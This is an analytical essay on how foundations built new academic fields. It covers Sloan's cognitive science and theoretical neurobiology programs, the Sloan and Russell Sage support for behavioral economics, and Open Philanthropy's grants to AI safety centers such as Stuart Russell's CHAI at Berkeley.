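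The most serious difficulty is that every line in the diagram joined only two disciplines. Eleven productive partnerships could exist without anybody working on the common objective, and the committee, whose members would not judge one another's subjects, was badly placed to say how the partnerships' work would fit together. Sloan's condition likewise meant that it paid people to talk across disciplines but did not require them to build anything that joined them all. By 2003 Miller preferred to speak of "the cognitive sciences", in the plural, and some veterans of the program doubted that it had succeeded.

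### A society, a journal and degree programs

Roger Schank and Eugene Charniak, who worked on artificial intelligence, and the psychologists Allan Collins and Donald Norman founded the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1977, before the 1978 report and the grants that followed it. Collins, Schank and Norman incorporated the Cognitive Science Society in 1979, and the journal became the society's own in 1980. Sloan may have helped the society grow by paying for seminars where its future members met, but the journal probably would have appeared without the grants.

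University programs are a more likely result of the money, although it is hard to tell how many would exist without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, more than ninety universities in North America, Europe, Asia and Australia have cognitive science programs. In North America, 33 institutions offered a bachelor's degree in the subject by 2018, but only four had cognitive science departments that granted doctorates. A university can assemble a bachelor's degree from courses that other departments already teach, but a doctoral department has to hire its own professors. The small number of these departments therefore suggests that few universities were willing to treat cognitive science as a discipline.

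For several years the grants produced lively seminars and symposia, and according to Miller many scholars became familiar with and tolerant of work in other disciplines. Then Sloan stopped, and Miller regretted that it had not followed up the initiative. In 1991, about a decade after the Sloan seminars had flourished, the National Science Foundation considered an initiative of its own at a planning workshop. Two years later it held a workshop on teaching cognitive science to undergraduates, with eighteen participants from colleges and universities, as Stillings (1993) reported in *Undergraduate Education in Cognitive Science*.

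One of the smaller grants, to Michael Gazzaniga at Cornell Medical School, may have had the largest effect. Miller writes that it enabled him to start what became cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and perception. Around 1990 two other foundations, the James S. McDonnell Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts, put $12 million into the field over three years. Elizabeth Pennisi's *Two Foundations Collaborate On Cognitive Neuroscience* reported that more than a dozen universities were competing for six grants of $1.2 million each. The other $4.8 million could fund individuals. Kathryn Fraser Dupont's *New Funding For Cognitive Neuroscience* described two-year research grants of $30,000 a year, with a preference for work that joined at least two parts of the field, and one-year grants for scientists who wanted postdoctoral training in a new subject.

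McDonnell and Pew thus took over funding for one line of the hexagon, and they gave a larger share of their money to people than Sloan seems to have done. Miller's claim about Gazzaniga is a recollection. New ways of imaging the living brain were also drawing psychologists and neuroscientists together at the time, so cognitive neuroscience would probably have appeared without the Sloan grant, though perhaps a little later.

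### Did the disciplines merge?

Núñez, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *What happened to cognitive science?*, tried to settle the question with data. They distinguished a multidisciplinary subject, in which several disciplines study the same thing side by side, from an interdisciplinary one, in which they merge into something coherent. They assumed that cognitive science had set out to become interdisciplinary, and they looked for evidence in four places:

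- the affiliations of the authors of 1,020 articles published in *Cognitive Science* since 2000
- the journals linked to it by citations in 2000, 2007 and 2014
- the disciplines in which professors in the doctoral departments had trained
- the courses that the 33 North American bachelor's programs required

On the first two measures, psychology had largely absorbed the field. Psychologists were also overrepresented among the professors. None of the professors had a background in anthropology, one of the six disciplines in the hexagon.

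The bachelor's programs had little in common. Núñez and colleagues counted how much of the required coursework was explicitly about cognitive science, meaning that the program itself offered the course or the course title mentioned the subject. Such courses made up more than half of the required coursework at only 8 of the 33 institutions, and a quarter or less at 18. Seven institutions required none. They concluded that the original program had "failed to transition to a mature inter-disciplinary coherent field". The Cognitive Science Society (2025) was still using the coursework figures in material for a roundtable on higher education.

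The society's second journal, *Topics in Cognitive Science*, published commentaries in reply. Gentner (2019), in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, argued that the founders had never wanted a single theory. She sent the article to two of them, Norman and Collins, and asked them about this. Norman replied that he "most definitely did NOT believe" there would ever be one coherent view of cognition, and pointed out that physics and biology do not have one either. Collins said he had not thought about the question and had only wanted a journal for related work in artificial intelligence, psychology and computational linguistics.

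These answers are less decisive than Gentner suggests. Both men were recalling their intentions from forty years earlier, after reading an article that called their project a failure. In 1977 Collins had described the journal as one more "trapping in the formation of a new discipline" (quoted in Goldstone 2006, *The Import and Export of Cognitive Science*). Miller, who helped to write the report on which Sloan based its grants, was still drawn in 2003 to "the original dream of a unified science". The founders evidently wanted different things. Norman's comparison with physics also doesn't answer the finding about courses, because physicists disagree about a great deal but universities broadly agree on what a physics student has to learn first.

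Gentner agreed that psychology had become too dominant. She counted authors in the first two issues of *Cognitive Science* in each decade and found that psychologists wrote about a quarter of the papers in 1978 and over half in 2008. Those samples are small, but she also cited the psychologist Richard Cooper's larger analysis of the fields authors listed when submitting papers.

| Field listed by authors | Share of submissions, 2002–2006 | Share of submissions, 2015–2019 |
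|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 78.0 percent | 70.7 percent |
| Linguistics | 21.3 percent | 25.2 percent |
| Artificial intelligence and computer science | 25.3 percent | 11.6 percent |

The shares total more than 100 percent because authors could list several fields. Psychology's share had stopped growing, but the share from artificial intelligence and computer science, which had supplied half of the journal's founders, had fallen by more than half. Gentner noted that many researchers in artificial intelligence now work in industry on projects that do not require thinking about cognition.

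In *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science*, the anthropologist Andrea Bender (2019) accepted most of the data but questioned how well they measured anthropology. Psychology has ten to a hundred times as many potential contributors, so even a field that welcomed both disciplines equally would publish far more psychologists. Anthropologists also prefer to write books. She described an article in *Cognitive Science* that drew on 51 sources, more than half of them anthropological. Only two had appeared in anthropology journals, so a count of citations by journal would have largely missed the discipline.

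Bender then found that 55 of the 442 topic contributions in *Topics in Cognitive Science*, or 12 percent, dealt with anthropology or culture or used anthropological methods. But that journal's editors deliberately look for work outside the mainstream, whereas *Cognitive Science* mostly reflects what researchers send in. Her count shows that editors can find such work if they make the effort, but not whether the disciplines come together on their own.

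The best counterevidence comes from an earlier citation study, *Dynamic Animations of Journal Maps* (2009), which measured the betweenness centrality of journals. A journal scores high on this measure if it lies on many of the shortest paths between other journals in a citation network. *Cognitive Science* scored high in every year. It sat at the edge of cognitive psychology and connected it with computer science, education research and other specialties that had few other links to each other. So a journal can have mostly psychologists as authors and still carry ideas between disciplines, which is close to what Sloan had asked its grantees to do.

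Other replies were more optimistic but less specific. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.’s (2019) ‘What happened to cognitive science?’*, said that the criteria did not reflect the nature of the field and that its research and teaching were thriving. *Missing the Forest for the Trees* accepted that the account was accurate for cognitive science as defined in the late 1970s, but argued that the field was alive and had taken another path.

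The evidence supports Núñez and colleagues' claim that no integrated discipline formed, but their critics are right that a field can be useful without becoming one. Neither side measured the effect of Sloan's money. Núñez and colleagues studied articles from 2000 onward, roughly twenty years after the grants, and did not compare universities that had received Sloan money with others. Gentner's count starts in 1978, when the mix of disciplines was fairly even, and psychology gradually came to dominate after Sloan's support had ended. Longer support might have slowed that change, but psychology was also much larger than most of the other disciplines and had departments that could hire people who wanted to study cognition.

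### Physicists in brain laboratories

Sloan returned to brain research in the 1990s with a more limited idea. Neuroscience then had many experimenters but few theorists, who use mathematics to work out, for example, how groups of nerve cells might hold a memory for a few seconds after a stimulus ends. J. Anthony Movshon, a neuroscientist at New York University, recalls a colleague saying that in a mature science theorists tell experimenters what to measure, but in neuroscience experimenters were telling theorists what to model.

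Charles Stevens, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, proposed recruiting people trained in mathematics, physics, engineering or computer science to work in experimental laboratories, where they would learn enough biology to become useful theorists. Weaver had drawn physicists into biology in the 1930s, but mostly by funding established researchers. Stevens took the idea to Hirsh Cohen, a program officer at Sloan. According to The Transmitter's *Long-standing theoretical neuroscience fellowship program loses financial support*, the foundation started centers in 1994 at five institutions: Brandeis University, the California Institute of Technology, New York University, the Salk Institute and the University of California, San Francisco. It divided $7 million among them over three years, or about $470,000 a year for each center if split equally, and renewed the grants in 1997 for three more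 years.

As with Doty and Ford's arms control grants, the scientist who proposed the program worked at one of the five institutions that received the money. But Sloan did not ask the institutions to reorganize or create a new department.

Some centers hired professors, but most of the money went to postdoctoral researchers, who work in someone else's laboratory for a few years before they look for a permanent job. This was the right stage to fund, because a physicist who has just finished a doctorate already knows the mathematics but needs a year or more to learn biology. A laboratory head who pays a postdoctoral researcher from an ordinary research grant has promised the funder results, and so needs someone who will be productive right away. A fellow with separate funding cost the laboratory little and could start slowly.

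Ann Kennedy, now at the Scripps Research Institute, told The Transmitter that her fellowship helped her get a place in David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech, because Anderson could try out the arrangement without risking his own funds. She said it also gave her time to think about problems in the abstract, which few researchers have.

Sloan was also using this method in molecular biology. With the US Department of Energy, it paid for postdoctoral researchers to learn the subject so that they could analyze genetic data. The Sloan Foundation's *1999 Annual Report* lists nine new awards that year, several of them to people with doctorates in physics, mathematics or engineering. Each award lasted two years and cost $100,000, including overhead.

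At that price, the $7 million for theoretical neurobiology would have paid for 70 fellowships in the first three years alone. The Transmitter puts the program's total at more than 100 over three decades. Either each fellowship cost much more, or the centers spent much of the money on professors and other things, or the total leaves some people out.

The centers took turns hosting a four-day meeting every summer. Faculty and fellows presented unfinished work and argued about subjects such as the nature of working memory, and well-known scientists from outside were invited too. The meetings mattered because each center was small. A theorist who was one of a handful at Brandeis could meet most of the others in the program once a year. The cognitive scientists lost that opportunity when Sloan's money for their symposia ran out.

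### Swartz takes over

Sloan usually supports a new project for a few years and then ends its funding. Cohen persuaded Jerome Swartz, an engineer who had created the handheld barcode scanner and become interested in the brain, to continue the program. Swartz's foundation became a co-sponsor in 2000, according to its *Sloan-Swartz Centers for Theoretical Neurobiology*. It later added centers at the University of California, San Diego, Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, Columbia, Yale, Princeton and Harvard, for a total of eleven.

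Sloan's annual reports suggest that it left the field gradually. In 1999, while the renewed grants to the centers were presumably still running, its only new grants for neuroscience research were $30,000 for a workshop at Caltech and $30,000 for a conference at MIT. The *2004 Annual Report* lists a single grant for theoretical neurobiology, $16,000 for a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor. The *2005 Annual Report* no longer includes the subject in its list of contents. Sloan still awarded research fellowships to young neuroscientists, including 16 in 2004.

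This handoff was more deliberate than most in the earlier cases. The funders who followed Rockefeller in molecular biology arrived for their own reasons, and Ford left its area centers waiting for money from a federal law that Congress never funded. Cohen found a specific person to take over the funding while Sloan was still paying. The weakness was that Swartz's foundation depended on one donor's fortune. According to The Transmitter, its annual income has been negative since 2012 and its assets have shrunk steadily. After more than three decades it is closing the program because of "financial constraints", and nobody has announced a new funder.

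The closure does less harm than it would have in 2000. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor, compared the end of the program to seeing one's children go off to college. He said that in the 1990s his colleagues often complained that theorists were out of touch with experimental data, and that he very rarely hears this now.

### Where the fellows went

Brandeis University's *Distinguished Alumni of the Swartz Center at Brandeis* lists 31 former trainees and describes them as holding faculty positions. Most do, at universities including Emory, Boston, Duke and Cambridge, but the list also includes an engineer at the chip company Qualcomm and a scientist at Sandia National Laboratories. Ten of the 31 work outside the United States, in countries such as Spain, Brazil, South Korea and Sweden. The list notes that many of the center's other trainees are still postdoctoral researchers,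 but it doesn't give the total number trained, so it's unclear whether the 31 are most of them or a small share.

Some of the fellows did well by other measures. Farzan Nadim, who is on the Brandeis list, won one of Sloan's general research fellowships in 1999 as a young professor at Rutgers. Movshon, whose own university had a Sloan center, was on the three-person committee that chose that year's winners in neuroscience. This was not improper, but the circle was small, and an award from the same foundation, on the advice of people it already supported, is not independent evidence that the training worked.

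Paul Miller, who directs the Brandeis center, told The Transmitter that only a handful of places did computational neuroscience when the program began, and that now "every major research university in the world probably has a professor" with those skills. Miller trained at the center himself, and the other scientists who praised the program to The Transmitter also came from institutions it had funded. Their accounts are useful because they saw the change from inside, but they are not neutral.

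Not every theorist came through the program. New York University describes its center as part of a larger group with an interest in theory, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun and several psychologists. Faster computers and larger sets of brain recordings would also have increased demand for people who could build mathematical models.

### Why the neurobiology centers may have done better

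By the 1990s neuroscience had departments, laboratories and permanent jobs, some of them perhaps the result of Sloan's earlier program. A graduate of the neurobiology program, such as a physicist who had learned enough biology, could join one of those departments. But a young cognitive scientist usually had to get a job in psychology, linguistics or computer science and satisfy colleagues who judged people by the standards of that discipline. Weaver had declined to build biophysics in the 1930s because young physicists could not count on permanent jobs there. Sloan's two programs also suggest that a new field needs permanent jobs for the people it trains.

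The programs also required different kinds of change. In cognitive science, six disciplines were supposed to learn from one another, and it was unclear which of them had to give anything up. In theoretical neurobiology, a few dozen people had to learn one new subject, and the money paid for the time this took. Someone who has learned both mathematics and biology keeps those skills after the money runs out and the seminars stop, and can teach them to students.

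Two other explanations are harder to rule out. One is how long the funding lasted. Sloan and Swartz supported theoretical neurobiology for more than thirty years, while Sloan's funding for cognitive science seems to have lasted only several years. Cognitive science might look more coherent if Sloan had run seminars in the field until 2010. If Sloan had closed the neurobiology centers in 1997, few people might remember them.

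People have also applied a harder test to cognitive science than to theoretical neurobiology. Núñez and colleagues asked whether cognitive science had become an integrated discipline with its own curriculum. Theoretical neurobiology never tried to become one and would probably fail the same test, since most of its trainees work in departments of biology, physics or mathematics. Cognitive science would do much better if critics asked only whether it had changed its parent disciplines. Gentner writes that psychologists can now propose theories about the structure of the mind and build elaborate computational models, and credits cognitive science with a large part of that change.

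A researcher could test the effect of the neurobiology centers by comparing institutions that got them at different times. Five had a center from 1994, and six other strong institutions got theirs through Swartz between about 2002 and 2007. The researcher could count the theorists on staff at all eleven each year, along with the experimental papers that used a mathematical model. If the program made a difference, the original five should have pulled ahead before 2002, and the others should have started to catch up afterward. Sloan may have picked the five because they were already moving toward theory, so the count would have to begin several years before 1994.

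The fellows also need a comparison group, so the centers could publish the names of everyone they supported, including those who left research, and compare them with rejected applicants. For cognitive science, the equivalent would be to compare universities that received Sloan grants with similar ones that did not, starting before 1978 and looking at joint papers, shared students and appointments across departments.

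## Sloan, Russell Sage and behavioral economics: funding a small group of people

Behavioral economists use findings from psychology to study how people make economic decisions. Their main claim is that people depart from rational choice in predictable ways, for example by minding a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size.

Most economists had already accepted that people make mistakes. The economist Richard Thaler explained in an article for Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, that economists could ignore random mistakes because they cancel out on average. If many people err in the same direction, the mistakes do not cancel, and a theory that leaves them out will make wrong predictions.

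Between 1984 and 1992 the Sloan Foundation and the Russell Sage Foundation, a smaller New York foundation that supports social science, ran a program to bring this work into economics. They made modest grants to a small group of people and helped them meet, rather than setting up university centers as Sloan later did for theoretical neurobiology. Russell Sage still pays for a summer school in behavioral economics.

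### Thaler's year at Stanford

In the mid-1970s Thaler was an untenured professor with a list of human behaviors that standard economics could not explain. In 1976 he read an article by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about the predictable errors people make when they judge probabilities. He later wrote that it had changed his life.

Kahneman was about to spend 1977–78 at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS), and Tversky would be nearby in Stanford's psychology department. Thaler persuaded the health economist Victor Fuchs to give him a post for the year, with an office on the same hill. According to CASBS, he and Kahneman took long walks together and taught each other how psychologists and economists think. That year Kahneman and Tversky finished "Prospect Theory", their 1979 article on how people choose between risky options, and Thaler decided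 to go "all in" on combining psychology with economics.

All this happened several years before Sloan or Russell Sage made a grant. But Ford had endowed CASBS. The retreat Bernard Berelson had complained about suited Kahneman and Thaler well, though nobody at Ford could have planned their meeting.

### Wanner asks how to help

Eric Wanner had a doctorate in psychology from Harvard and edited Harvard University Press's series on cognitive science, whose advisory board included Kahneman and Tversky. He joined Sloan in 1982 as a vice president and program officer. According to *About Eric Wanner*, a profile by the American Academy of Political and Social Science, he started Sloan's initiatives in behavioral economics and cognitive neuroscience.

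Wanner met Kahneman and Tversky at a cognitive science conference in Rochester, invited them for a beer, and asked how a foundation could bring psychology and economics together. Kahneman answered that nobody could honestly spend a lot of money on this. He also said it was futile to support psychologists who wanted to influence economics, and that economists willing to be influenced needed the support. The Russell Sage Foundation reprints his account from a 2008 interview.

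The advice was sound because economists decide whom economics departments hire and what economics journals publish. An economist who learned some psychology could get a job in an economics department and train students there, but a psychologist with opinions about markets usually could not. Kahneman's advice is more persuasive because it went against the interests of his own discipline, although he also gained a collaborator from it. The first grant paid for Thaler to spend a year with him at the University of British Columbia.

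Accounts of this grant differ. Kahneman has more than once credited it to Russell Sage, while an article in the *Chronicle of Higher Education* says Sloan made it in 1983. Sloan is more likely, since Wanner worked there until he became president of Russell Sage in 1986. Kahneman has dated the Vancouver year to 1983–84, but the career summary in socialscience.international's *Richard Thaler* puts it in 1984–85.

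### A narrower program

Sloan at first meant to support two approaches. The first was Herbert Simon's, which rejected the economists' model of rational choice entirely and held that people cannot consider every option and so settle for one that is good enough. The second was Kahneman and Tversky's, which kept rational choice as the standard for how people ought to choose and studied how people actually choose differently. By 1985 the second approach had become dominant in the program, according to *A History of Behavioral Economics and its applications* (Svorenčík and Truc, 2022).

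When Wanner moved to Russell Sage, the program moved with him, and the two foundations supported it together. In *A Sense of Mission*, a history based on foundation archives and interviews, Heukelom (2012) describes the program's resources as relatively modest. He thinks its main contribution was to give Kahneman, Tversky, Thaler and their associates a sense of common mission. He attributes this partly to Wanner's careful management and partly to American foundations' common habit of choosing a person or small group and supporting them until they succeed.

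The group's members needed each other's support. In June 1986 they attended a conference at the University of Chicago, where the finance economist Merton Miller and others attacked them. Wanner recalled that some of the papers were "brutal" and tried to laugh behavioral finance, the study of how investors' psychology affects prices, out of existence. That year the *Journal of Business* published an issue on the dispute, which Svorenčík and Truc think prompted Thaler to start a column called "Anomalies" in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. In 14 articles between 1987 and 1991 he described findings that standard economics could not easily explain. The column brought the group many more readers among economists than a specialized journal would have.

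The program had less success in keeping experimental economists, who test theories in the laboratory. They insisted on paying subjects according to their choices and never deceiving them, whereas Kahneman and Tversky relied on questionnaires about hypothetical choices. The program's working group on experiments met for the last time at Caltech in February 1988. Experimental and behavioral economists then worked separately until the 1990s, when both became interested in topics such as fairness and cooperation.

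### The Roundtable and the summer schools

Sloan stopped its support in 1989. In 1992 Wanner asked the participants what research looked most promising and where it might help with practical problems. Most thought working on policy would improve the research, but some doubted the research was ready. One praised the program for supporting basic research with no immediate use.

Russell Sage's trustees then closed the program and redirected a much smaller annual budget toward social policy. They decided not to choose the policy problems themselves. In a letter of August 11, 1992, Wanner told the participants that the foundation would set up a group of researchers, the Behavioral Economics Roundtable, and support it for the next five years.

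This moved many of the decisions from a program officer to the people he had funded, though Russell Sage still supplied the money. Weaver had done the opposite in the 1930s, relying less on committees as he learned biology. A panel of specialists knows the subject better than a foundation's staff but may prefer applicants who think like its members. Svorenčík and Truc describe the Roundtable as both the main promoter of the field after 1992 and a gatekeeper. It had grown to 28 members by 2013, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Behavioral Economics Roundtable Member Colin Camerer Named 2013 MacArthur Fellow*.

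The Roundtable gave small grants to younger scholars. Russell Sage's awards in behavioral economics could be very small. Its *Psychology and Economics* lists one of $5,000 in July 1996. After a meeting with Sloan in 2008, the foundation awarded $26,055 for a committee to find areas of federal policy that behavioral economists could help reform, according to its *Behavioral Economics and Federal Government Policy*.

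Members also taught a summer school, suggested by Kahneman, that began in 1994 and brought together about 30 advanced graduate students and junior faculty for two weeks every other year. Colin Camerer, a Caltech economist and founding member of the Roundtable, has said there were not enough good papers in 1994 to fill a doctoral course. The summer school therefore offered training that few students could get at their own universities. Russell Sage Foundation's *Summer Institute in Behavioral Economics* (2026) announced the sixteenth session, organized by David Laibson, who had once attended as a student or young professor, and Matthew Rabin. If every session had 30 participants, about 480 people have attended.

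### Posts, prizes and policy

The clearest result is the number of jobs. According to *Richard Thaler and the Rise of Behavioral Economics*, leading universities have hired and given tenure to dozens of specialists in the field. The University of Chicago hired Thaler in 1995, nine years after the hostile conference there. Behavioral economists also set up research groups in Zurich, Amsterdam, Bonn and elsewhere in Europe.

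The program did not need its own journal. Several journals already covered the subject, including the *Journal of Behavioral Economics*, founded in 1972, but Thaler and his colleagues published mostly in the leading general journals, where other economists would have to notice their work. In 2008 the classification system economists use for their publications added a code for behavioral economics.

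The Nobel prizes are weaker evidence. Kahneman won in 2002, but mainly for the 1979 article, which the program had not funded. The program has a better claim to some credit for Thaler's 2017 prize. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) notes that Thaler is considered, with Robert Shiller, the founder of behavioral finance, the work that Miller and others had ridiculed. Still, Thaler had chosen his subject by 1978.

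Behavioral economists took longer to turn to policy. In 1997–98 Thaler, Camerer, Rabin, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec spent time together at CASBS, which had been trying to assemble such a group for several years. They talked a great deal about whether governments should steer people away from bad decisions, and Thaler believes these conversations led to *Nudge*, his 2008 book with the lawyer Cass Sunstein. A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that leaves people free to choose, such as enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. By 2017 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, had counted 202 institutions that applied behavioral research to public policy.

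Whether nudges work well is less certain. Svorenčík and Truc cite a 2022 analysis that found no evidence that they do after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. They also cite an article by Loewenstein and the psychologist Nick Chater, who think nudges have had "disappointingly modest" results and have distracted governments from changing laws and institutions. Loewenstein's criticism is especially credible because he belonged to the program as a young researcher.

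Svorenčík and Truc wrote their history for a National Academies study of the field's first 40 years. The Sloan Foundation (2020), one of the field's original funders, gave $600,000 for the study. Even so, their draft does not flatter the program, and it gives a good deal of space to the researchers the program left out.

### Would the ideas have spread anyway?

Much of the important work came before the program. Thaler (2016) notes in *Behavioral Economics* that his first paper on the subject appeared in 1980, soon after "Prospect Theory", and that Simon and the psychologist George Katona had published on it in the 1950s. Economists had also begun to take the psychologists seriously. In 1979 David Grether and Charles Plott, at Caltech, tried to disprove a finding called preference reversal, in which people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. They paid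 their subjects and tried to rule out a dozen other explanations, but the reversals remained.

Two other groups suggest what might have happened without the foundations' money. In 1982 Simon, Thaler and others founded the Society for the Advancement of Behavioral Economics, whose members drew on a wider range of traditions. Sloan paid for one of the society's early conferences but did not give it the continued support that Thaler's group received. The society suspended its activities in 1988, revived in 1992 without the members of the Sloan and Russell Sage program, and remained on the margins of economics. In Germany, Reinhard Selten had been running economic experiments inspired by Simon since the 1950s, and his students spread to other European universities.

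The society's fate suggests that the foundations mattered, but its members also differed from Thaler's group in other ways. Many of them wanted to replace the standard model, whereas Thaler and his colleagues amended it with mathematics economists already used. Even Simon's 1978 Nobel prize did not produce a lasting group of behavioral economists around him. Timing also helped Thaler. The historian Esther-Mirjam Sent argues that Simon criticized economists when they were confident, while Kahneman and Tversky arrived when several of the discipline's main theories were in trouble. Economists then began to rely more on data, which made experiments easier for them to accept.

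The ideas would therefore probably have reached economics without the program, through experimental economists in the United States and Europe if not through Thaler. The foundations probably sped this up and helped determine which version became dominant. Their largest separate contribution was probably the summer school, because universities had little reason to teach a subject that few of their economists accepted.

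### People or centers

Russell Sage had spent $8.3 million on behavioral economics by about 2011. That is about $330,000 a year, less than the roughly $470,000 a year that each of Sloan's five neurobiology centers received at the start. The $8.3 million leaves out Sloan's own grants in the 1980s, but Heukelom's description of the program suggests they were not large. Camerer called the program "the best social-science investment any foundation has ever made", though he was among those who benefited.

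The table compares that spending with grants for centers. The last column adjusts them roughly for the rise in consumer prices.

| Grants | Amount | In 1998 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Russell Sage, behavioral economics, 1986 to about 2011 | $8.3 million | About $9 million |
| Sloan, five neurobiology centers, 1994–97 | $7 million | About $7.5 million |
| Ford, Harvard arms control program and center, 1973 and 1977 | $7 million | About $22 million |
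| Ford, center near Stanford, 1950s | $10.35 million | About $63 million |

Behavioral economics cost its funders very little relative to the number of professors and courses that followed. Russell Sage could leave most salaries and overhead to Cornell, Caltech and the other universities that employed the researchers. The group also had two of its most productive years at CASBS, so some of the $63 million should be counted as a cost of behavioral economics.

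Sloan and Russell Sage could focus on a small group of people because economics already had departments, journals and students, and economists only had to accept a new kind of research. Ford could not have built Chinese studies by funding a few sabbaticals, because hardly any universities had jobs for the people it trained.

Funding a small group can also fail, and one successful case doesn't show how often that happens. Suppose, for illustration, that a program like Russell Sage's costs $9 million and either succeeds or leaves nothing behind, while a $63 million endowed center is certain to last. The small programs cost less per success only if more than one in seven succeeds. Nobody knows the real rate, since historians have little reason to write about small grants that came to nothing. One well-documented disappointment is Clark Hull's circle at Yale, which Rockefeller supported.

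## What AI safety philanthropy repeats

Between 2016 and 2021, Open Philanthropy committed about $119 million to two university centers that study the risks of advanced AI. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley does technical research, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown advises policymakers. Open Philanthropy was also studying the history of philanthropy in those years, and the researcher who wrote its main report on new fields later handled the grants to CSET.

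### The history Open Philanthropy studied

Muehlhauser picked his cases partly because they resembled the field of AI risk as he and his colleagues saw it in mid-2016, and partly because good sources existed. He studied bioethics fairly closely and looked more quickly at seven other subjects, including cryonics, molecular nanotechnology, the conservative legal movement and animal advocacy. He did not write up any of the Rockefeller, Ford or Sloan programs in the earlier sections.

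His main conclusion was that funders have tried most of the obvious ways to build a young field, and that these often work. For academic research, he listed workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships, centers and requests for proposals, in which a funder announces a subject and invites applications. He also found that fields differ greatly in who pays for them and in how much their growth depends on outside events.

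The finding is encouraging for a new funder but doesn't help much in choosing between a center and a fellowship. It may also be too optimistic, because Muehlhauser looked for candidates in his colleagues' earlier research and in collections of philanthropic achievements, including a casebook that Open Philanthropy described as covering "100 of the highest-achieving foundation initiatives". If most failed efforts also included workshops and centers, their presence in the successful ones is very weak evidence that they helped.

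Bioethics is his best example of success. In the 1960s new treatments such as heart transplants raised moral questions that American doctors mostly preferred to avoid. The Rockefeller Foundation helped to start the Hastings Center, and in 1971 the Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. When government commissions and courts took up medical ethics in the 1970s and 1980s, these scholars were the available experts. In 1972 none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in the subject, but 84 percent did by 1984.

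Muehlhauser put philanthropists' spending on bioethics at $10 million to $20 million through the 1970s and thought they "got lucky" with the results. The comparison with Europe supports him. Medical societies in Britain and the Netherlands kept control of medical ethics, and bioethicists there had much less influence. American funders did well to have people ready, but they could not have arranged for doctors to leave medical ethics open to outsiders.

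Muehlhauser drew his warnings from cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. Cryonicists preserve people at very low temperatures in the hope that future medicine will revive them. Advocates of molecular nanotechnology want tiny machines that could build objects atom by atom. Muehlhauser found that advocates in both fields courted the public before they had done much technical work, and were dismissive of the cryobiologists and chemists whose help they needed. According to one cryonicist, cryobiologists retaliated by keeping cryonicists out of their professional societies and threatening to boycott a company that sold them storage vessels.

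He was careful about how much this explains, since both fields might have stayed small simply because most scientists doubted their central claims. Still, he advised anyone worried about AI to win over AI researchers instead of attacking them.

His account of law and economics, which applies economic analysis to legal questions, follows the historian Steven Teles and describes methods closer to those of the older foundations. Henry Manne, a law professor and gifted fundraiser, ran economics seminars that 40 percent of federal judges had attended by 1990. He also ran the Olin fellowship, which paid economics students to take law degrees, and 16 of its 33 fellows found academic posts. From the early 1980s the John M. Olin Foundation paid for programs at leading law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt pressure to follow. The Olin fellowship resembles Sloan's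 later program to retrain physicists as neuroscientists, since both paid people with one skill to acquire another.

### A donor and five years of money

Open Philanthropy's staff were surprised by how often a funder, rather than a future employee, had led the creation of a successful nonprofit. *History of Philanthropy Case Study* (Karnofsky, 2016) summarizes one example, researched by Ben Soskis. The philanthropist Ed Scott wanted an institute to study how rich countries' policies affect poor people. He recruited Nancy Birdsall to lead it, and in 2001 he committed $25 million over five years to the new Center for Global Development.

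The subject was already crowded. A similar institute, the Overseas Development Council, had closed the year before, and another opened at Brookings in 2005 and lasted only five years. The people Soskis interviewed repeatedly mentioned the size of Scott's pledge. Todd Moss, who worked at the center, explained that people will not leave a good job at the World Bank or a university for an employer that might be unable to pay them in two years. Some competing institutes had to bid for short contracts from the United Nations and government agencies, which left them little time for research they chose themselves.

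The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, another Washington research institute, began with much less. Its founding funder gave $175,000 in 1981 and $150,000 the next year, and asked it to find other supporters. Adjusted for inflation, Scott's center received about fifteen times as much a year. Both institutes did well, so a large pledge is not essential. Karnofsky suggested that the difference arose because the budget center had a distinctive purpose from the start, while Birdsall had to develop one among rivals.

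Two successes cannot show how often such bets work. Karnofsky also had a stake in the example, because Open Philanthropy had given the Center for Global Development $3 million earlier that year. Moss's argument about hiring still makes sense whatever the success rate, and Open Philanthropy gave it as one of its reasons for funding CHAI.

### Stuart Russell's center at Berkeley

Stuart Russell is a computer scientist who co-wrote one of the most widely used AI textbooks. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years so that he could start CHAI. Seven other professors from Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan joined him, all of them computer scientists except Tom Griffiths, a psychologist. Much of their planned research concerned how a machine could learn what people value, for example from text and video.

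According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), the center would help researchers learn about AI safety and would give the subject a secure place within AI. The funder also cited its impression from Muehlhauser's unfinished study that paying for new academic centers "is a very common part" of successful field-building. This citation is the clearest evidence that history influenced an AI safety grant, but it has the weakness already described. Ford's behavioral sciences program also paid for a center, and the program's director thought that several of its main projects had failed.

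The choice of Russell fits the warning from cryonics much better. Open Philanthropy thought he cared more about the risks than any other comparably senior academic it knew of, and he had a good reputation among AI researchers. When it later paid a publicity firm $17,000 to promote his book *Human Compatible*, it was backing popular outreach by someone his colleagues could hardly dismiss as an outsider.

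Russell expected to spend $1.5 million to $2 million in the first year and eventually about $7 million a year. The grant averaged $1.1 million a year. He already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, $280,000 from the Defense Department's research agency, and $1.5 million spread over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. Most of this money was already committed, and he did not plan to announce a center without substantial new funding. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for the decision.

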